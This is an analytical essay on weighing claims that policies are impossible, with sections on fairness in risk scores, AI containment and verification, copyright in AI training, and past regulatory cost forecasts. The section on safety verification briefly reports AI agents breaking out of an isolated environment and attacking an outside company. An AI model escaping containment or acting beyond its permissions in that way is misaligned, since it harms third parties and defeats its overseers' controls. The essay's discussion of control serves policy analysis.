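We can also be too suspicious of someone who raises a second objection after we have answered the first, since they may have had both from the start. In the testing case, the company could honestly complain about a lack of staff, receive more staff, and then complain about the trial, because there are two conflict sets. To tell honest objections from excuses, we can ask for a full list before we answer any.

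### Double crux

A related technique tries to find the point on which a disagreement turns. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, calls it *double crux*. Suppose one person believes a statement A and another denies it. They look for a second statement B that meets three conditions:

- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B was false.
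- The person who denies A would accept it on learning that B was true.

In CFAR's example, two people disagree about statement A, that pupils should wear school uniforms. B might be that uniforms reduce unhelpful class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to investigate. If it isn't, the two people can look for a statement C that B depends on, and continue until they reach something they could research.

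Before searching for cruxes, the two people should define their terms and choose a specific case to discuss. CFAR also recommends that they search separately before comparing notes, so that neither is swayed by the other's answers, and that they write their cruxes down.

A break-even calculation can supply the crux. Suppose the regulator wants the law and the company opposes it, but both agree that testing would cost $100.72 million and the disaster would cost $20 billion. They can ask whether testing would cut the probability of disaster by at least about half a percentage point. If the regulator would drop the law if the true figure were 0.1 percentage points, and the company would accept it if the figure were 2, they have a double crux. If the company would still oppose the law at 2 percentage points, the figure is not a crux for the company, and the regulator should ask what would change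 its mind.

CFAR describes its account as closer to a folk recipe than a finished product, and Sabien marks the handbook version, *Double Crux*, "Preliminary/tentative". When *Double Crux* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suspected that the crux itself might matter little, and that the technique might work mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. If that is right, the technique could still be useful between colleagues but would be much less so in a public hearing, where both sides are trying to win.

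### Costs that resist pricing

Some effects have no obvious price. The trial might expose testers to disturbing material, or a late launch might make a blind customer wait longer for a tool that would help her get around. HM Treasury says its summary figures cannot include effects that nobody can express in money, but that decision-makers should consider those effects alongside the figures. Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) adds that a project whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs is not automatically poor value for money.

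A break-even calculation can help here too. If testing would cut the risk by one percentage point, it would prevent $200 million of expected damage at a cost of $100.72 million, for a net gain of about $99 million. Someone who opposes the law because of an unpriced cost can then ask whether avoiding that cost is worth more than $99 million. The answer may be obvious even without a price for that cost.

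Rights are harder to fit into the procedure, because many people think it is wrong to trade them for money. Suppose the testers could complete the trial only by reading customers' private conversations. An analyst could estimate how much compensation customers would demand, but a customer might reasonably reply that her messages are not for sale. It is better to leave such a right off the list of constraints to relax. Some of the programs Chinneck describes let users mark constraints that the search must never remove.

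The next step is to look for other ways to run the trial, such as asking for volunteers who agree to share their conversations. If none turns up, the company can say the trial is impossible without reading people's messages against their will. This is still a cost-conditional claim, because the company *could* read the messages. But the cost is now explicit, so anyone who thinks the right to privacy should give way to protect others from a disaster can say so openly.

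### Uncertain and self-serving estimates

The exact figures in the testing case are invented. In practice, people may disagree widely about the weekly cost of delay and the size of the harm. HM Treasury recommends *sensitivity analysis*, repeating a calculation with different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. When it raises Willow's equipment costs by 40 per cent, the project's net value falls from £582,000 to £432,000, so the project is still worthwhile.

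The testing law is far more sensitive to its assumptions. The table shows how many percentage points the plan with 50 testers would have to take off the probability to break even.

| Cost of each week's delay | Total cost | Harm of $2 billion | Harm of $20 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $50.72 million | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| $50 million | $100.72 million | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
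| $100 million | $200.72 million | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest. Unless the parties can narrow these ranges, the calculation will not settle their argument, but it does show that studying the size of the harm would help them more than debating testers' pay.

It can also be unclear whether a plan exists at all. Chinneck notes that for many complicated problems, a program's failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists, because the program may have started its search in the wrong place. The same is true of most policies. A consultant who finds no workable plan may not have looked hard enough, and a single workable plan would refute a claim of outright infeasibility. Proving such a claim requires an argument that covers every plan, like the argument that eight weeks do not fit into six.

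Like the Coal Board in *Edwards*, the company also benefits from a high estimate. CFAR observes that people in an argument have an incentive to hide how their beliefs fit together, so that their opponents will attack the wrong points. A company that expects lawmakers to use its answers against it has the same incentive. It might say that each week of delay costs $150 million, or refuse to say what payment would change its mind.

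Regulators can check a company's claimed cost of delay against what the company does. If a week's delay costs $50 million, hiring ten testers for $720,000 to launch two weeks sooner would avoid $100 million in delay costs. A company that complains about a ten-week wait but has not tried to hire anyone either does not believe its own figure or faces an unmentioned obstacle, such as a shortage of people with the right security clearance. Regulators can also compare the figure with what the company has told its investors and with what it lost the last time it launched late.

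### When "feasible" hides a cost

People who support a policy can hide costs as well. An advocate of the testing law might say that complying is feasible and would cost only $720,000, which covers the hiring but leaves out the $100 million cost of the delay. Another might say that the company can comply without launching late, but not mention that this assumes a six-week trial. If that advocate also claims all the benefits of an eight-week trial, they are combining the low cost of one policy with the high benefits of another. The same seven steps will expose both mistakes.

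According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of a less stringent rule gave figures for the costs and savings to businesses, but not for the health benefits people would lose, such as avoided early deaths. A reader who looks only at the totals could conclude that weakening the rule costs almost nothing.

The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2025 memo from the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The memo lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". Some benefits are impossible to quantify, so the exemption may be reasonable in itself. It becomes misleading if agencies can count unmeasured benefits when they repeal a rule but must produce figures when they defend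 one.

Official guidance does not reliably prevent such omissions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) reports substantial agency noncompliance with the analytic requirements of Circular A-4, the federal government's guide to weighing costs and benefits. It expresses doubt that either the 2003 version or the 2023 revision would fix this. A listener should therefore ask for the same list of requirements, prices and payers whether a policy is said to be feasible or infeasible.

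## Requirements on AI systems said to be technically impossible

A mathematical proof can show that a set of requirements is impossible to meet, and critics of AI rules can cite several such proofs. But a proof applies only to the requirements as it defines them, and a proposed rule may require something slightly different. Other claims of technical impossibility have no proof, and whether they are true depends on how well the AI system is supposed to work.

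### Fairness conditions that conflict

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores that one such tool, COMPAS, had given to defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants given that rating reoffended.

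Both sides could be right about the figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both must make some kind of mistake more often about one of them. The proof uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- **Base rate (*p*):** the share of the group who reoffend.
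- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rates high-risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of mistaken high-risk ratings, and dividing by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

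FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, and that the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both. Out of 1,000 people in group A, 500 reoffend and the tool catches 400 of them. Those 400 are 80 per cent of its high-risk ratings, so it also wrongly rates 100 people as high-risk, which is 20 per cent of the 500 who do not reoffend. Out of 1,000 people in group B, 200 reoffend. The tool catches 160 of them and wrongly rates 40 people as high-risk, which is 5 per cent of the 800 who do not reoffend. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk rating if they are in group A than if they are in group B.

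The tool can have equal false positive rates. The designer can equalise any two of the three measures for these groups, but the third will then differ.

| What the designer equalises | PPV (A / B) | FNR (A / B) | FPR (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| PPV and FPR | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% |
| FNR and FPR | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

The designer could move from the top row to either of the other rows by changing some ratings at random, but this would make the tool less accurate. The three equalities form a conflict set.

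The same thing happened in Broward County, where 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. An earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), reports a false positive rate of 45 per cent for black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The false negative rate was 28 per cent for black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three conditions for scores that express a probability. The first is that scores are accurate within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 30 per cent reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same is true of people who do not reoffend.

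Kleinberg and colleagues found only two cases in which a score can meet all three conditions. One is *perfect prediction*, where the available information shows for certain who will reoffend. The other is *equal base rates*, where both groups reoffend at the same rate and giving everyone the same score is enough. Chouldechova's formula allows one more exception, for a tool that never rates anyone high-risk by mistake, though few real tools are that accurate. Such a tool has a false positive rate of zero for both groups, even if it misses some reoffenders.

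Kleinberg and colleagues' result holds however the scores are produced, so a court cannot avoid it by replacing the software with a judge who estimates the same probabilities. But mathematics does not fix the base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, so the recorded rates depend partly on whom the police arrest and could change if policing did.

A lawmaker could also stop requiring exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to count the combinations of error rates, on a grid of possible values, that satisfy all three equalities. They found 3,640 combinations with no difference allowed between the groups, and 199,314 with differences of up to 10 percentage points allowed. Even with a margin of 5 points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, as they do in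 Broward County.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can *approximately* meet their conditions only if prediction is approximately perfect or the base rates are approximately equal. The two findings are compatible, because a margin of 5 points permits quite a large difference in base rates. When Bell and colleagues tried their approach on five real datasets, however, for some groups they found no selection of people that met the conditions without making the predictions less reliable. This happened with male and female pupils taking a Ukrainian test, even though their base rates differed by only about 6 points.

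A margin in percentage points can also make an inequality look smaller than it is. If the PPV in our example rose to 95 per cent for both groups, the false positive rates would fall to about 4.2 and 1.1 per cent, well within 5 points of each other. Far fewer people would suffer from a mistaken rating, but those in group A would still be four times as likely to get one. Whether that is fair enough is a value judgement that cannot be derived from the theorem.

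The harm also depends on what a court does with the rating. Chouldechova shows that, among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty for a high-risk rating multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In our original example, if a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, group A's members who do not reoffend serve an average of 1.8 months more. If it adds two months, the difference is 0.3 months. If a court used the rating to offer people help instead of punishing them, the problem would be different, because a high-risk rating would no longer carry a penalty.

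So a law that demanded exact equality on all three measures would be outright infeasible for almost any real tool used on groups with different base rates. The proof does not establish the much broader claim that "fair AI is mathematically impossible." Lawmakers can require any one or two of the equalities, or set a margin for all three, but they have to choose which mistakes matter most.

### Checking every program for harm

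Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm humans. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Germany's Max Planck Society, which runs the institute where two of the researchers worked, announced the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

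Their proof builds on the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell which will happen for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
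3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. So the checker's answer about the new program would reveal whether T stops.
5. No procedure can reveal this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

The argument is valid, and the idea is not new. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge trace it to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. But CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about procedures that must be right about *every* program. Engineers usually want to know about one particular program, which they can write to be easier to check. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still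 has a proof.

Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to run only if its developer has shown that it is safe. The regulator only has to recognise a good demonstration of safety and refuse everything else. It does not need a perfect harm checker, because it does not have to sort every program correctly into safe and harmful. If the developer submits the program from step 2 and nobody can work out whether T stops, the regulator refuses it, which may block a harmless program but avoids letting a harmful one run.

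The rule excludes some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the example, a program searches for an even number that breaks this pattern and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture in more than 250 years, so a cautious regulator would have to refuse the program.

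Pérez-Acle proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable. Any set of rules, however long, that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve some safe program of roughly the same length as the rules. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly concludes that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case beyond a certain level of complexity. Regulators could approve more programs by adding rules, but some safe programs would always remain unapproved.

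This loss may be small in practice. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause trouble. Developers don't need such programs, for example one that misbehaves if Goldbach's conjecture is false. However, random programs are not much like useful AI systems, so the simulations do not show how many useful systems a developer could prove safe.

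The opposite rule, which lets every program run until somebody shows that it is harmful, has a different weakness, which is that a program might cause harm before anyone can prove it is unsafe. Seeing a program do something forbidden is proof, but watching it behave well for a thousand steps does not prove that it will behave well on the next one.

Real computers have limited time and memory, so a regulator could ask only whether a program is safe for its first million steps. The theorem does not rule out answering that question, since the regulator could always run the program in isolation for that long. But Pérez-Acle shows that, for some programs, any checker that is always right needs essentially the whole time limit. If the rule covered a year of operation, the check might take about a year too. This is a cost-conditional limit, and for many products the check would be prohibitively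 expensive.

#### The standard of proof

How much the rule gives up depends mostly on what counts as "shown to be safe". The strictest standard is a mathematical proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why passing tests is a weaker standard. One successful attack shows that a program has a weakness, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every attack, which no finite list of failed attacks can do. Their example is OpenAI's agents, which in July 2026 broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses.

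A proof would rule out every attack of the kind it covers, but Kang and Kim warn that it does not remove all risk. One reason is that a proof applies to a description of the system, so it does not account for anything the description leaves out, such as a faulty cable or a careless employee.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest building AI systems entirely from parts and operations already proved safe, instead of checking a finished system. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they describe a filter that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default answer. The filter works for any model that is certain to stop, but it makes the system slower, and the default answers may make it less accurate. They say the main practical difficulty is writing a program that recognises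 every unacceptable output. This is easy when the rule is that a number must lie between 0 and 1, but very hard when advice must not harm anyone.

Developers do not have a proof of general safety for today's frontier models. A law that required one would in effect ban them, at least for now. A regulator could accept weaker evidence, as regulators do when they approve medicines after trials, but then it would sometimes approve a harmful system by mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice the best we can hope for is a small error rate. The theorem does not determine how small that rate has to be, or how many useful systems we should give up to reduce it.

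#### What "contained" assumes

The claim about superintelligence also rests on an assumption about cost. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. A machine that nobody switches on will not harm anyone, but it does not count as contained under this definition. They mention complete isolation, but object that it would forgo the machine's enormous potential benefits.

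Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. Without this assumption, the theorem about arbitrary programs would not apply to the superintelligence. CSER replies that developers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and doubts that even a very capable AI would need to. Alfonseca and colleagues think the restrictions that make a program checkable would rule out the help we want with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but that would mean we cannot guarantee safety while keeping all of the benefits, which is a reason to ask how much we would lose.

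In its reply, CSER acknowledges that a program can be predictable in principle and still be too complicated for anyone to foresee what it will do. If AI systems turn out to be uncontrollable, this complexity is a more likely reason than the halting problem.

### Training without copyrighted material

A House of Lords committee studying large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, asked about the options for building models without copyrighted data. In written evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) answered that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", a claim it had no theorem to support.

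OpenAI's reason was that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, photographs, forum posts and scraps of code. It considered one alternative, using only public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago, and said this might be an interesting experiment but would not produce systems that "meet the needs of today's citizens".

OpenAI claimed that a model trained without copyrighted material would not be good enough, not that training one was impossible. It used two standards for "good enough". "Today's leading AI models" is a fairly clear standard, because people can compare models on the same tests. "The needs of today's citizens" is much less clear, because a model that summarises documents well but knows little about recent films might meet a hospital's needs but not a teenager's.

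The claim is therefore cost-conditional, and the condition is that the model must not lose performance. Dropping that condition, as in the relaxation method, makes the rule possible to follow, and the useful question is then how much performance a developer would lose. The answer depends on the exact rule, because "without copyrighted material" could mean several things.

| Rule | What a developer could train on |
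|---|---|
| No copyrighted material at all | Works in the public domain |
| Only freely reusable material | The public domain, plus works that their owners let anyone reuse |
| Only material used with permission | All of the above, plus works that the developer pays to use |

OpenAI's sentence is about the strictest of these rules. Its example is narrower than necessary even for that rule, because the public domain also includes recent works. In the United States, for instance, documents that federal employees write as part of their jobs generally have no copyright. The other two rules allow a great deal of copyrighted material, because an owner who grants an open or paid licence keeps the copyright. Many authors who complain about AI training want developers to ask their permission and pay them, and a rule requiring both would not require developers to do what OpenAI called impossible.

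#### How much text is freely reusable

A developer following the middle rule would have plenty of data to start with. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents an eight-terabyte dataset of public domain and openly licensed text.

This undermines the impression readers could easily get from OpenAI's evidence that the only alternative to current practice is to train models on books old enough to be out of copyright. It does not refute what OpenAI said, however, because openly licensed text is usually still under copyright, and the size of a dataset does not show how good a model trained on it would be.

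OpenAI's claim that a leading model needs more than freely reusable text is plausible but unproven. To refute it, critics would have to show that a model trained only on such text can match a leading one, not just that it works. The fairest comparison is between models trained with the same amount of computing power, because leading models also benefit from a great deal of it. Even if small models trained on freely reusable text did well, the restriction might hurt larger models more, because they generally need more text and a developer limited to freely reusable text will run out sooner. Settling the question would require training two very large models with the same computing power, one on freely reusable text and one on everything, which would be extremely expensive.

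#### What permission would cost

Paying for licences is another way to get more text. In its evidence, OpenAI listed material licensed from third parties as one of its three main sources of training data. It mentioned a deal with the Associated Press and said it expected to reach more soon. So OpenAI could evidently get permission from at least some owners of valuable material.

Getting permission from everyone would be much harder. A news agency has a legal department and a large archive to sell, while a forum may contain posts by a million people, many using false names. Even if each would accept a dollar, finding them might cost far more than paying them. A developer could leave out whatever it could not license, but this again raises the question of how much worse the model would be. A legislature could also change what counts as permission, for example by letting an organisation grant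 licences on behalf of all authors and share out the money.

OpenAI told the committee that it believed copyright law does not forbid training. If that is correct, developers do not need permission under the present law, and the dispute is about whether the law should change. OpenAI could reasonably argue that requiring permission would make models worse or more expensive, or would favour companies that can afford licences. These are serious objections, and a legislature should want figures for each, even though the word "impossible" suggests that none are needed.

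Another problem with the standard of a "leading" model is that it is relative. Models trained only with permission could improve every year and still never lead, as long as rivals could train on everything. But if the same rule applied to all developers, one of their models would lead, whatever it had been trained on. Such a rule could still make OpenAI's models worse in absolute terms, and perhaps weaken its position against companies in countries without the rule.

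## How earlier claims that a rule could not be met turned out

OpenAI's claim about copyrighted material is hard to check because no rule has forced a leading developer to do without such material. Companies in other industries have made similar claims about rules that later took effect, so we can compare their predictions with what happened.

### The vinyl chloride standard

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC, a plastic used in pipes and flooring. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told US government researchers that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma. No more than 30 Americans a year developed this liver cancer. By May, 13 vinyl chloride workers were known to have died of it.

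The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, decided to cut the permitted exposure to vinyl chloride from 500 parts per million (ppm). The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection on an advocacy website, includes a warning from the Society of the Plastics Industry that none of its members could operate under the limit government researchers had proposed. The collection also reports that a working group of the Manufacturing Chemists' Association described anything below 50 ppm as "uneconomic and all but impossible to meet" in March 1974, and that a Hooker Chemical representative predicted in July that the rule would eliminate at least 50,000 jobs. Time's *Of Mice and Men* gave a much larger figure of 2.2 million, but this was the number of jobs in industries that relied on PVC, not a forecast of how many would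 disappear.

OSHA's final rule, published in October 1974, limited vinyl chloride exposure to 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, with peaks of up to 5 ppm for 15 minutes. Manufacturers sued. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), they relied on a consultant's study, the Snell Report. It found "significant engineering uncertainty or infeasibility" below an average of 2–5 ppm in plants that made the gas, and below 10–15 ppm in plants that made PVC. It also estimated that the price of vinyl chloride would rise by about 4 per cent if plants had to reach 2–5 ppm, and by about 72 per cent if they had to reach an undetectable level. Since the report estimated a price increase for the lowest level, the objection based on it was at least partly about cost.

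The court upheld the rule, telling the manufacturers that they needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". But it also agreed that the plants would not be able to reach 1 ppm for every type of job. The manufacturers could still comply, because the rule required them to use whatever engineering and working methods were feasible, get exposure as low as practicable, and give workers respirators where that was not low enough.

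Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) criticised the court for giving feasibility so little attention. It accepted that closing an industry might be better than exposing workers to a carcinogen, but said that anyone making that choice should know the consequences. It quoted an observer sympathetic to the government who doubted that "three cheerleaders" on the bench would make the standard any easier to meet.

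The industry complied within 18 months. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review for the US Congress, puts the total cost at $228–278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's technical consultant had forecast. Most of the changes were ones OSHA had expected, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating more of the work. Nobody had foreseen a new "stripping" process, which went on sale within a year and improved PVC production while reducing exposure. The industry lost some production capacity and its costs rose, but both effects were modest.

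The predictions of ruin were wrong, but they may have been honest. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that there was no real evidence from working plants of how to reach 1 ppm, and OSHA's own consultant shared the industry's pessimism. The claim about 50 ppm is harder to defend. Dow Chemical had set a 50 ppm limit in its own plants in 1961, and the court mentions evidence from a 1974 hearing that both kinds of plant could get below that level.

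### California's zero-emission cars

The carmakers who objected to a Californian rule in the 1990s had a much better case. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 per cent of the new cars that the largest manufacturers offered in the state in 1998, 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. In practice, this meant battery-electric cars.

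Carmakers said that batteries cost too much and ran down too soon, and that few people would buy the cars. The carmakers were largely right about the batteries of the time. An expert panel appointed by the board concluded in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be in commercial production by 1998. The next year the board dropped every requirement for the years before 2003, and in return the carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road. Later amendments let them meet much of the 2003 requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars, and a lawsuit caused further delay. General Motors leased out roughly 1,100 of its EV1 electric cars, then took them back and crushed most of them.

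Batteries then improved a great deal, helped by lithium-ion cells first developed for portable electronics. In 2023 about a fifth of new cars sold in California ran on batteries alone, twice the share that the board had originally wanted by 2003. The mandate may have contributed, since Tesla earned money in its early years by selling programme credits to other carmakers. But cheaper batteries and public subsidies also helped, and the effects of all three are hard to separate.

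The carmakers' claim that they could not sell large numbers of electric cars was plausible for 1998 but false as a permanent claim. Even for 1998, whether it was true probably depended on how much money they were willing to lose, because they could build short-range electric cars and might have sold enough of them at a heavy loss. Nobody knows how large the loss would have been, because the board relaxed the rule before anyone had to comply.

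### What the systematic comparisons found

Two cases are too few to show how often such claims prove wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment studied eight OSHA rules, using published case studies for three and commissioning new research on the other five. For some rules it examined only one of the industries affected. The table compares the forecasts made before each rule with what happened.

| Rule | Forecast | Outcome |
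|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust in textile mills (1978) | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead in secondary smelters (1978) | $150 million of investment | At most about $20 million, with most of the required controls missing |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals (1984) | $23.7 million a year | At least modestly more |
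| Formaldehyde in foundries (1987) | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |
| Grain handling (1987) | $5.9–33.4 million a year after savings | Too little data on cost; few if any closures |
| Sensor-operated power presses (1988) | $182 million a year in savings, for $49–77 million in costs | Almost nobody adopted the technology |
| Platforms for cleaning and repairing tall buildings (1989) | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

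Industry representatives had argued that six of these rules would be unworkable, but companies complied with five of them without the predicted damage.

Lead was the exception. OSHA expected the smelters that recover lead from old batteries to install new equipment and eventually switch to new technology. The only American smelter of this kind to use one promising process went bankrupt, and the price of lead collapsed. Most companies relied on respirators, protective clothing and better hygiene instead. In 1994 most plants still had more lead in the air than even the previous limit allowed. They had spent far less than OSHA forecast, mainly because they had not done what it required.

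The power press rule failed for a different reason. It allowed factories to trigger their presses with sensors, a method that had worked well in Europe, as long as an independent body certified the equipment. No suitable body wanted the job, because the risk of expensive lawsuits was too high and the likely income too low. OSHA had judged the rule economically feasible, and most of the other parties had missed the problem too.

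The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledges that its eight rules are not a representative sample, but argues that this strengthens its findings because it chose a disproportionate number of rules that people had expected to be difficult. However, it also used published studies where it could, and two of those covered vinyl chloride and cotton dust, which it calls classic cases. It chose only two rules more or less at random, those on power presses and platforms, and both achieved less than OSHA had promised. Two rules are too few to prove much, but their results are a reason not to generalise from the classic cases.

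Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, used a larger sample of 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated the cost of only 3. An earlier version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), which covered 25 rules, explains the method. It counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within the forecast's own range of error or within 25 per cent of a single predicted figure. It also separated three things that a forecast can get wrong.

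| What regulators forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or exposure reduced | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

A rule's total cost can be lower than forecast even when the forecast got the unit cost right. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install filters at $1 million each, but only 60 do so. The total is $60 million instead of $100 million, although each filter cost what the regulator predicted. The public also gets less benefit from the rule. Something similar happened with OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, where spending fell far below the forecast mainly because many companies did not fully comply.

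For rules made by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of *unit* cost were too low about as often as too high. Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits to pollute. These rules were heavily over-represented in the sample.

The EPA later reviewed some of its own cost forecasts. Its interim report of March 2012 covered five case studies, and the preliminary findings appeared to show that it had overestimated costs. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association for construction companies, disagreed. AGC's *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) says that in the association's experience the EPA consistently underestimates compliance costs. The full report, EPA (2014), contained four case studies, and the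 agency said that a lack of comprehensive cost data had often limited them. *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations* (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, 2014) says that the four studies examined five regulations using a common framework. That is a better method than comparing studies that define cost differently, but five regulations are too few to establish a general tendency.

In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) made 34 comparisons in nine further case studies and found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs, and the same tendency for benefits. A regulator who lowers the estimated costs of a new rule on this evidence should therefore probably lower its estimated benefits too.

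Dividing each forecast by the actual cost and averaging the results can also mislead, because the average can be above 1 even when the forecasts are not biased. If an agency predicts that each of two rules will cost $100 million, and one costs $50 million while the other costs $150 million, the agency was right on average. But the two ratios are 2 and about 0.67, which average 1.33, as if the agency had overestimated costs by a third.

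Most of these studies test forecasts by regulators, who have less reason than companies to exaggerate. Harrington and colleagues deliberately considered industry forecasts only as an influence on the official ones. But they describe a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with the spending each sector reported. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 per cent too low to 156 per cent too high, and the industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The data were crude, so the study only weakly supports the reasonable suspicion that companies overestimate more than regulators do.

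### Why forecasts are wrong

Innovation is the usual explanation for cost forecasts that are too high. In 1986 no one had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, a coolant that does not damage the ozone layer. A few years later most new American cars with air conditioning used it. Regulators find it hard to allow for such inventions because a court may ask them to show that companies can comply, and existing equipment is safer evidence.

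Harrington and colleagues point out that when an industry's protests delay a rule, companies can use the extra time to find cheaper ways of complying. When the rule takes effect, the original cost forecast looks absurdly high, although it might have been about right if the rule had applied at once.

Exaggeration is another explanation. Before Congress set up a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide in 1990, industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s permits sold for about $150. Part of the gap came from cheaper rail freight, which had made low-sulphur coal more attractive independently of the law. A company can also give a high estimate without trying to mislead anyone. If it doesn't know whether a rule will be adopted, it has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply, so it may quote the price of standard equipment.

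These estimates can affect the official forecast, since regulators get much of their data from the companies they regulate. Companies also complain when an official forecast is too low, but nobody has the same incentive to complain when it is too high.

Some companies have a reason to make compliance sound easy. Harrington and colleagues mention DuPont, which held patents on several substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals and may have seen a ban as a chance to gain customers. If a large AI developer says a safety rule is feasible, its smaller rivals may still be unable to afford to comply.

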